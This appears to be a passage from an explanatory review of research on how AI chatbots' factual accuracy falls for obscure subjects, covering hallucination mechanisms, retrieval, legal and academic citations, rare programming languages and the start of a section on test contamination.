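Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. By default, the model has active internal features that lead it to say it lacks the information. When a question concerns someone the model has a lot of information about, such as Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress these default features and the model answers. For an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

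This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but never learned the fact in question. The name may appear often enough in the training text to turn off "I don't know", so the model gives a plausible answer instead. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. These are also individual cases, so they do not show how common such errors are.

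If the mechanism is common, confident errors should be most frequent for subjects of middling fame. GPT-4's results in *Head-to-Tail* fit this prediction: it gave fewer wrong answers about little-known subjects than about well-known ones. The town's mayor may be a typical half-familiar subject, named in a few dozen news stories, none of which gives the year she took office. A spot check on famous names will not reveal this problem. Adding an invented name would show whether the model can abstain at all, but a model could pass both tests and still be wrong about the mayor.

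Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

Once a model starts to answer, some kinds of question make it easy to invent something plausible. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on made-up subjects, using 15 relations, or links between a subject and a fact about it. For some relations, models use roughly the same simple calculation to get from any subject to an answer. The more closely a relation fitted this pattern, the more often the invented answers were of the right type for the question. The proposed explanation is that the calculation produces a suitable-looking answer even when the model has no information about the subject, but so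 far the evidence is correlational.

### Interference from famous neighbours

Sometimes the wrong answer is a true fact about something more famous. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake about the novel *Choke*, since Chuck Palahniuk did write the better-known book of that name. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the question had not included the word "singer".

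They reproduced the effect by training models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their words but had different endings, in the way that "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". One member of each pair was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that ending to the common prompt, where it was correct. This rate, R, followed

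R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 5:1 to 50:1. Errors also increased when the distinguishing word made up a smaller part of the prompt. Since the researchers set the ratios themselves and every training statement was correct, this is causal evidence, but for artificial text. Their check on OLMo, an open model with public training data, found the same tendency for real facts, though only as a correlation.

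An earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), used the idea to predict errors with high accuracy before the model had generated an answer. It removed the less common part of a question and checked whether the model's likely answers changed. If deleting "singer" made almost no difference, the model was probably not using the word.

Smith and colleagues suggest a more general reason for interference. A model stores more facts than it has independent internal dimensions, so the facts' representations overlap, and retrieving one fact also brings up traces of others. The model can recall a fact when that fact's signal is stronger than the noise from these traces. Repetition strengthens the signal, and extra weights reduce the noise by giving the facts more room. This theory fits their data on references, but they acknowledge that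 the data do not rule out other explanations.

It also conflicts with a finding by Zhang and colleagues that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models. Their experiment used models with at most 13 billion weights and pairs of statements designed to be confused. In the tests on real facts described above, larger models consistently recalled more obscure facts, so the finding is weak evidence that a larger model would do worse on obscure subjects overall. A larger model may still be more likely to give the famous neighbour's answer when it gets an obscure subject wrong.

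A tester who asks only about famous subjects won't see interference, because the answer that displaces the others is the right one. If a model always said Chuck Palahniuk wrote *Choke*, it would be correct for most people who asked, but wrong whenever someone meant the novel by Stuart Woods.

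## Do thinking and web search close the gap in current models?

Most of the tests described so far asked a model to answer immediately, using only its weights. Many current chatbots generate intermediate text, called thinking, or search the web before answering. Thinking can only draw on what the model learned in training, but a search can add facts that were not in the training text.

### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

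When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases because the answer is wrong either way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to distinguish them.

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts, which an automated process took from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions.

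Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both resemble pre-training, when the model probably had to predict the words of this article. Four more questions leave the article out. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the other three. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

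The researchers asked 13 models each question eight times with thinking and eight times without, producing about 4.5 million responses. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are right. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking. It knows the fact only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions, so a model that names the bassist under both wordings but misses the band under one does not count as knowing the fact. A model recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

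Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model. Each "encoded and recalled" figure is the share of facts GPT-5 encoded multiplied by the share of those it recalled (0.984 × 0.778, for example).

| GPT-5 | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
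| Facts encoded | 98.4% | 90.7% | 7.7 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 77.8% | 52.9% | 24.9 points |
| Facts encoded and recalled without thinking | 77% | 48% | 29 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 93.8% | 79.3% | 14.5 points |
| Facts encoded and recalled with thinking | 92% | 72% | 20 points |

When GPT-5 answers without thinking, differences in storage explain little of the 29-point gap between popular and rare facts. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, its score on them would have risen only from 48 to 52 percent. Recalling them as well as popular ones, without storing any more of them, would have raised it to 71 percent.

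Thinking raised recall by 26 points for the least-viewed articles, where recall was weakest, and by 16 points for the most-viewed. This cut the gap in recall between them from 24.9 to 14.5 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because they count any fact GPT-5 knew in either mode, and models occasionally failed to recall a fact with thinking on that they had recalled without it. There was still a gap of about 20 points between popular and rare facts.

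Thinking helped models much less with facts they had not stored. Calderon and Yona (2026) report in a Google Research post, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of those they had not encoded. These facts need no chain of reasoning, so thinking most likely helps a model recall what it has already stored, and would do little for a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

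Rare facts still seem to be missing from small models, but these results suggest that large models store many of them and sometimes fail to recall them. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with a billion weights failed to encode 85 percent of the facts in WikiProfile, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23 percent. GPT-5 failed to encode only about 5 percent, so most of its errors had to come from recall. Repetition in the training text still matters, as Kandpal and colleagues showed by deleting documents from it, but in a large model it may affect how easily the model produces a fact more than whether the model has stored it. A wrong answer about an obscure subject therefore does not prove that only a bigger model could get it right.

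A right answer also doesn't show that a model can answer the reverse question. The chamber's chatbot might name a firm's owner but fail to name the firm when given the owner. About half of GPT-5's failures on encoded facts came from the reverse questions alone. The model did well on the reverse questions for 91 percent of encoded facts when it could choose from four options, but for only 74 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

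The 48 percent is not the accuracy a user would see, because a user asks one question at a time, usually in one direction, while the test requires four passes out of four. The 91 percent does not cover the whole long tail either. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, which is a prominent place even if few people visit the page. The test leaves out anything without an article, such as the plumbing firm on Mill Road, and the model may have nothing stored about it.

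The rule for encoding is also looser than the rule for knowing, since one pass out of two is enough. That pushes encoding close to 100 percent for all subjects and leaves little room for a gap between popular and unpopular ones. Even so, encoding failures rose almost sixfold, from 1.6 percent for popular articles to 9.3 percent for unpopular ones, while failures to recall an encoded fact roughly doubled, from 22 to 47 percent. A stricter test of encoding would probably find more rare facts missing, though recall would still account for much of the gap.

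### Where closed-book accuracy stands

WikiProfile covers models from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests newer ones on factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, answering 79 percent correctly at its highest setting. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, about 4 percent.

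Artificial Analysis calculates that rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 4 percent therefore does not mean four wrong answers in every hundred questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines the other 38. Its hallucination rate is 2 divided by 40, or 5 percent. If it had guessed at all 40 and missed every time, its accuracy would still be 60 percent, but its hallucination rate would be 100 percent.

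A low rate therefore indicates that a model abstains when it lacks an answer, but doesn't measure how many answers it has. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion weights, has the third-lowest rate, 8 percent, and presumably declines most of the questions. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 percent of the questions right and has a net score of 67 on a scale that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it failed to get right.

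None of these figures estimates accuracy in ordinary use. The latest version of the test dropped questions that no longer distinguished between models because they had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. People using a general assistant will ask plenty of easier questions, while visitors to the chamber's website may ask harder ones, about firms about which almost nothing has been written. The overall scores also do not show how far accuracy falls between famous and obscure subjects.

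Most graders look for a single right answer, which can hide gaps in what a model recalls about one subject. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions about facts on which published sources disagree. One sample question asks for the two birth dates that different sources give for Mother Teresa, 26 and 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models gave both accounts on only 52.4 percent of the questions. On nearly all the rest, it gave only one.

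Larger models and thinking improved results on ElephantBench but did not close the gap. Models tended to give the account that appeared in more text, so frequency matters within a subject as well as between subjects. The questions come from little-read web documents but can concern famous people such as Mother Teresa. A spot check that asked for her birthday and accepted 26 August would not detect this problem.

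### Adding a search

With retrieval, a model can read an answer instead of having to store it in its weights and recall it. In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested this with PopQA, its set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. For each question, software fetched the best-matching paragraph from Wikipedia and gave it to the model. With a retriever called Contriever, davinci-003's accuracy rose by 7 points, to about 41 percent.

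The gain from retrieval came mainly from obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with retrieval than davinci-003 did without it. On popular subjects, retrieval made little difference to davinci-003 or made it worse. Over the whole test, retrieval changed 17 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 10 percent from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88 percent of the cases that improved but in only 14 percent of those that got worse, so the new errors usually came from paragraphs that lacked the answer.

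The researchers got better results by using retrieval selectively. They set a popularity cut-off for each type of question and fetched text only for subjects below it. For subjects above it, the best version had the model write its own background paragraph before answering. This version reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best method that handled every question the same way.

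These were old models with a crude search, but Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *To Call or Not to Call*. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, things and other subjects from real chats, and an AI judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. Forcing the models to search raised the scores of six open models by 0.11 to 0.20, but barely changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it did so for 32 percent of the subjects and scored 0.85.

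An average that barely moves can hide large gains and losses on individual subjects. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, search made 44 percent of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it more factually accurate, and 32 percent of the good ones less accurate. Choosing the better of GPT-5.5's two descriptions of each subject would have given it a score of 0.94. Part of that difference is luck, since its answers vary between runs and the better of two attempts will usually beat the average, but some of it probably reflects searches that helped and others that hurt. The averages also mix well-known and little-known subjects, so they can't show how much search helped with the little-known ones.

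Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026), in *Attribute or Abstain*, ran a test close to the chamber's intended use. In November 2026 they asked three systems about firms in six African countries, in English, French or Portuguese. Sixty-six of the questions were about named firms, 42 of them real and 24 invented. For a typical question, a system had to say whether a firm was operating, what its website was and which city its head office was in.

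One system sent the question to Google and passed the text of the top five pages to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with thinking off. The model had instructions to cite a page for every value and leave a field blank if no page gave one. The system supplied a supported value for 78 percent of the 198 facts that the researchers could find on a public page, and it left every field blank for all 24 invented firms. It did much better on invented names than the closed-book models in Giordano and Razniewski's test, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

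A more elaborate system using the same model did far worse. The researchers' own product, which plans searches and checks its results in several steps, never correctly answered a question about a named firm. It did no research on 45 of the 66 questions, and on 20 of the other 21 it reported other companies. When asked about Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, an invented firm, it returned 17 real firms, mostly in consulting, outsourcing or company registration. This is one unreleased product, so the result shows only that extra search steps do not guarantee better answers. Still, a deployer can infer little about a chatbot's accuracy on local firms from the fact that it "uses search".

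The 78 percent figure may be too high for the smallest firms, because it covers firms of varying size, including the large Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom. Of the 198 facts, 55 counted as answerable because one of the tested systems had found a page that stated them, which favours those systems. An AI judge decided whether each page supported each claim. Gibba and colleagues tried to check its decisions against those of two human annotators, but they report that the check failed because the annotators broke the written rules and failed some of the quality checks. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 98 percent of a sample, but the two could share the same biases.

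Search can also look better than it is when the model already has the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this in search agents, which run many searches in a row to answer one difficult question. On an established test called BrowseComp, some models could answer many questions without searching. The best got 44.5 percent right in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then let six models search a library from which they had removed every document that supported the answer. The models' average score fell to 6 percent, below the 26 percent they got without search. More than half of the agents' searches started from ideas in their own thinking instead of leads in the documents. The agents seem often to have guessed an answer from memory and searched for confirmation, then went off track when they found none.

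The same study tested models on 335 newly written questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43 percent, compared with 72 percent on BrowseComp, and the other ten models scored 14 to 36 points lower than they had on BrowseComp. People who used only web search solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves.

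Both sets are far harder than a normal query, and the new facts are recent as well as obscure, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of fame alone. It is still relevant to testing chatbots that can search, because asking one to name the president of France shows at most that it can confirm an answer it could have given without searching. To name the owner of a small plumbing firm, it would have to find an answer it didn't already have.

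### What search cannot repair

Sometimes the answer is not online. In the African test, the researchers found no public page for 32 of the 252 facts they asked about real firms, and they could not settle another 22. When no page has the answer, the best a chatbot can do is abstain. An invented firm is a fairly easy test of abstention because a search may return nothing that resembles it. A real firm whose website omits the owner's name is a harder test because the search returns a page about the right firm, and the model has to detect that the answer is missing.

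Even when a page exists, the search may rank it too low for the model to read. Older search methods such as BM25 match the question's words against each document. Newer ones, called dense retrievers, use a neural network to turn questions and documents into lists of numbers, and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for paraphrases, but the network learned from text in which some names are common and others rare.

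Dense retrievers can therefore have a long-tail problem of their own. *RPDR* (2026) describes cases in which rare names differ only in small parts, and the retriever mostly matches a common word such as "John". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that adding retrieval does not by itself close the gap for obscure subjects, because the retriever also fails on many of them. On PopQA, Contriever did better than BM25 overall but worse on the least popular subjects. A deployer who picks the retriever with the higher average score could end up with the weaker one for questions about local firms.

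Shared names make the ranking even harder, which helps explain why systems with retrieval gained so much when *LongTailQA* specified which subject each question meant. In the African test, the plain search system and a BM25 system sometimes confused firms with similar names. One answer about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" had a working citation to a real directory page, but the page listed a different company, Dana Drugs Limited.

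A long search can sometimes resolve such a mix-up. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent writing a biography of Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek diplomat with no Wikipedia coverage. A plain search for his name prominently returns a physicist. The agent ran 20 rounds of searches, which returned 245 results, and used the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, legal training and career dates to identify him. It kept 25 sources, none of them about the physicist, and its biography received a perfect score for precision. This is one case, and few chatbots would run 20 rounds of searches to answer a visitor's question.

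The model also has to read what the search finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed and found that models with search often answer from the short extracts in a list of results without opening the pages. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s analysis of four agents, a document that supported the answer influenced the agent's next few steps less than a third of the time. Neither habit matters much when the question is about the president of France, because nearly every extract will agree with what the model would have answered anyway. But when someone asks about the firm on Mill Road, the top extract may describe a plumber of the same name in another town, and a chatbot that reads no further will give that plumber's details with a real link beside them.

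## Does fame matter in professional tasks as well as in trivia?

Tests in law, academic research and programming suggest that the fall in accuracy described so far affects professional work as well as quizzes, encyclopedias and local directories. The size of the fall seems to depend heavily on how much the model has to supply from its training. Like the chamber's employee, a lawyer who wants an AI system for legal research may first try a famous example, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*. Most of her work, however, concerns cases that few people have read apart from the parties and their lawyers, so her check is sound only if the system handles those cases as well as it handles *Brown*.

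### Landmark cases and ordinary ones

The most detailed evidence comes from older models. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, on US federal cases. Most federal cases start in one of 94 district courts. Thirteen courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court sits above the courts of appeals. The researchers drew 5,000 published cases at random from each level, spread across years and, for the lower courts, across regions.

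The researchers asked 14 kinds of question. Nine had answers in existing records, such as who wrote the opinion. The other five, such as what the court decided, had no answer key. For these, the researchers took 100 cases from each level of court, asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. Contradictory answers cannot both be true, so the share of contradictions gives a minimum for the hallucination rate.

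On the questions with recorded answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 hallucinated 88 percent of the time. Overall, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. The table shows GPT-4's rates for ten of the questions. For the first six, the prompt included a few sample answers.

| GPT-4's hallucination rate | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
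|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What were the facts? | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 71% |
| How did the case reach this court? | at least 47% | at least 66% | at least 73% |
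| What was the main legal question? | at least 57% | at least 81% | at least 76% |
| What did the court decide? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The question about which court decided the case is easier by design for Supreme Court cases. The prompt includes the case's citation, which names the series of volumes that printed it, and each level of court has its own series. A Supreme Court citation therefore identifies the court, while a district court citation leaves 94 possibilities. Without that question, GPT-4's average over the rest of the first six rows is 67 percent for the Supreme Court, 63 percent for the courts of appeals and 58 percent for the district courts, which reverses the order. For the other three models, the Supreme Court still leads by roughly 3 to 9 points.

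The first row is weak evidence in either direction. Every case was real, so a model that always answered yes would make no errors, and Dahl and colleagues found that the models tended to answer yes.

The last four rows are better evidence, because they concern the content of the case and the citation doesn't reveal the answer. On average, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 53 percent of these questions for the Supreme Court, 76 percent for the courts of appeals and 74 percent for the district courts. These are minimum error rates, because repeating the same mistake doesn't count as a contradiction. The rate is much higher for the lower courts than for the Supreme Court, but it doesn't rise further from the courts of appeals to the district courts.

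Comparing only Supreme Court cases removes the difference between courts. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by PageRank, a score that is higher for cases cited by many others, especially by much-cited ones. Hallucinations became less common as prominence rose. For three of the four models, they fell sharply starting at about the 90th percentile, so those models did much better on roughly the most prominent tenth of cases than on the rest. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and worst on the oldest and newest cases.

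*Brown*, a landmark case that the Warren Court decided in 1954, is on the favourable side of all these comparisons. GPT-4 would probably have correctly named Warren as the author of the opinion. But it got the author wrong for 80 percent of the Supreme Court cases in the sample and 92 percent of the district court cases.

Checking the models on *Brown* would not have shown her how they went wrong, either. They attributed too many opinions to a few justices, some of them very well known. Llama 2, for example, named Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, far too often. This resembles the interference from famous neighbours described earlier. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about a dissent that a judge had never written, it also accepted the false premise for 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals cases.

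Models do not always do better on more influential courts. Among the courts of appeals, the models did relatively well on those covering New York and California, two of the most influential, but they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

The 58 percent figure probably exaggerates the errors a practising lawyer would have encountered. The Supreme Court sample represents every period from 1794 to 2015, so it includes many old cases that almost nobody asks about. A random sample of all cases can therefore make a model seem less accurate than it would be in practice.

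### Legal research with newer systems

More recent legal tests show how newer systems handle ordinary legal questions, but they don't separate famous cases from obscure ones, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) took 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade, described the legal problem in each, and asked 21 models without search access to list the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on a measure that combined the share of its citations that were right with the share of the court's citations that it found.

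This test is harsh because a model had to give volume and page numbers from memory and got no credit for a relevant case that the court did not cite. But on this and two similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific case or citation, rather than abstaining, in more than 94 percent of their low-scoring answers. Scores were much higher, between 40 and 96, when the prompt contained a citation and the model only had to judge or correct it.

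Legal research tools rely on retrieval. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a comparison published in October 2025, tested three of these tools and ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions from US law firms. The questions were typical of the firms' everyday work, so the test is much closer to a representative evaluation than one based on landmark cases would be. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. On the questions each system answered, the legal tools were 78 to 81 percent accurate and ChatGPT was 80 percent accurate. All four beat a control group of lawyers who worked without AI.

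These figures are far better than those for models working from memory, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, but such questions may be harder whether or not the law is well known. Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) that none of the market leaders took part.

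A tool can also find the right document and misread it. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts an error by Lexis+ AI in a 2024 test. The tool presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Most lawyers would notice this mistake if it involved a famous overruling, but fewer would with *Arturo D.* The vendors have since released newer products.

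Sometimes the search misses the right case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested what language models do when the authority that a court relied on is missing from the options in the prompt. Most of the language models picked one of the other options anyway, some of them more than four times out of five. If searches miss obscure cases more often than landmarks, a lawyer who tests on landmarks will rarely see this failure.

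Models also choose which cases to cite when they draft a document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25 percent of its citations, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o 1.2 percent, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.6 percent.

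GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had themselves been cited a median of more than 500 times. For GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations in each document. A lawyer reviewing a draft can quickly confirm the landmark cases she recognizes, but if she checks only those, she will miss every invented case. Many invented citations reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* refers to a public database of AI hallucination cases that had 2,203 entries in October 2026.

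A checker can also make the opposite mistake and count an obscure but real case as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examined the citations that four systems gave in response to 100 Ukrainian legal queries. Checked against a sparse database of court decisions, 15 to 21 percent seemed to be hallucinations, but a fuller database contained 1,173 of the 1,177 distinct citations. The first check had marked systems down for citing cases that the sparse database lacked. An incomplete reference source can therefore create an apparent fame gap, as short Wikipedia pages may have helped to do for obscure rivers.

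### Academic references

Citation counts make it easier to compare accuracy with fame for academic papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without search. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

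For real papers, the model's references became more accurate as the logarithm of the citation count rose. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced them almost word for word. For less-cited papers, it tended to get the title and first author right more often than the journal, volume and page numbers. Such a reference looks sound to a researcher who recognizes the title, and she finds the mistakes only when she tries to look it up.

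The sample is small, and the model chose the papers itself. The median paper had 818 citations, far more than most papers get, so the results are weak evidence about papers with only a handful.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

In programming, researchers can set the same problem in a popular language and an obscure one. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and gave them to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. For each language, the table gives the best score any model achieved with any prompting method and the number of public projects tagged with that language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

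| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% |

The prompt included full documentation for each obscure language, so missing facts about the language cannot explain the large drop in scores. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The 11 percent score came from letting a model see the results of running its program and revise the program up to five times.

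Lack of practice is one likely cause, but the inventors of these languages also made them hard to use on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. The scores also do not closely follow the project counts. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects. A perfect score in Python did not carry over to these languages, but the experiment does not separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

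Results are less dramatic for programming languages that people use at work. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) compares four popular languages (Python, C++, Java and C#) with four that it classes as less used (Racket, Shell, Elixir and TypeScript). The models averaged between 50 and 54 percent in the popular languages and between 45 and 62 percent in the others, so the best models did better in the less-used languages.

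Part of the reason is that the researchers used a small model to filter out easy problems. Because it was weak in the less-used languages, it probably left more easy problems in those languages. That may also explain some of the wider range of scores. Still, models that were within 4 points of each other in the popular languages were up to 17 points apart in the others. A company that writes its software in Elixir would learn little about which model to buy by comparing models on Python.

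Models can make mistakes even with a popular library, a package of ready-made code that programmers build on, if it changes quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 programs that models had written with LangChain and similar libraries for building AI applications, and found at least one library error in 84 of them. The most common error, accounting for 93 of the 228, was requesting a real component from the wrong place in the library. This can happen when developers reorganize a library after the model's training. Only 28 errors involved something that did not exist.

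Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that fetches current documentation and checks the code against it. On 300 further tasks, it reduced library errors by 38 to 55 percent, depending on the model. They did not compare these libraries with stable or little-used ones, so the study does not measure the effect of fame. The results still show why a well-known library can be a poor choice for a spot check. A model may have seen thousands of examples of it, most written for an older version.

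### When the prompt supplies the facts

Citing cases from memory depends almost entirely on stored facts, while in other professional tasks, such as summarizing a contract, the prompt supplies most of the facts. If the fame effect comes mainly from storing and recalling facts, it should be much smaller when the prompt supplies them. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions suggested the same, since models given the right paragraph did best on the rarest facts.

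Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *TailNLG*. They gave models facts from Wikidata, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing", and asked for a short text stating them in English, Spanish or Italian. Some facts were about well-known subjects, such as London or Google. Others were about obscure subjects, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, which had few entries in Wikidata and a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages.

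The researchers compared each text with a reference version that was either written by people or machine-translated from a human original. BERTScore estimates how similar the two are in meaning, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words they share. Higher scores are better on both. The table shows the results for three models in English and Italian.

| Model and language | BERTScore, well-known | BERTScore, obscure | ROUGE-1, well-known | ROUGE-1, obscure |
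|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, English | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Italian | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Italian | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Italian | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

In English, all three models did slightly better on well-known subjects by BERTScore, but the difference in words shared with the reference texts was negligible. In Italian, BERTScore showed no consistent difference, and the texts about obscure subjects shared more words with the reference texts.

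Draetta and colleagues suggest that models may add material when they write about famous subjects. One prompt gave two facts about Karl Marx: he was stateless and his wife was Jenny von Westphalen. The model wrote in Italian that Marx had been "apathetic toward citizenship, preferring to remain stateless", which nothing in the prompt supported. A model has less stored material to add when it writes about an obscure cartoonist.

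A third measure, perplexity, falls as a model gives higher probability to the words in a text. It was higher for obscure subjects with Llama and Qwen, as expected if those subjects were harder, but lower with Gemma. It is also a doubtful measure of quality here, because an unusual name is hard to predict even when the model copies it correctly.

These results fit the prediction that supplying the facts shrinks the fame effect, but they support it only modestly. The models were small, and the scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, not the share of facts that the model stated correctly. A difference of 0.04 in BERTScore is therefore not directly comparable to a fall of 20 points in accuracy.

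Sharma and Chopra's results also show that supplying information is not always enough. Their prompts contained the documentation for each language, and the models still failed at almost everything. Models have had an enormous amount of practice at turning facts into English sentences, but not at writing Befunge-98. When a lawyer asks for a summary of an unknown client's contract, she supplies the facts and relies on a well-practised skill, so a trial on a famous contract may predict the result fairly well. Such a trial will not predict the result well if she asks the model for precedents from memory. Applying the rules of an unusual tribunal falls in between, because she can paste in the rules, but the model may have had little practice in applying them.

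## Can a model pass a well-known test by remembering it?

A chatbot that recites the answer to the riddle of the Sphinx may still fail on a new puzzle. Models can also answer well-known tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning from memory, so a model's scores on these tests predict how it will do on new problems only if it works out the answers.

### How test items get into training data

Test makers usually publish their questions and answers so that other researchers can use them. Developers who collect training text from the web then pick up the test too. Even if they miss the original file, they may collect worked solutions, forum posts that discuss the questions, or papers that quote examples. Sometimes the answers are online before the test exists. In SWE-bench, a programming test, models have to fix bugs that people reported in 12 popular open-source projects written in Python.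 Programmers had already fixed those bugs in public, so anyone collecting training text could pick up the fixes, the discussions and the release notes.

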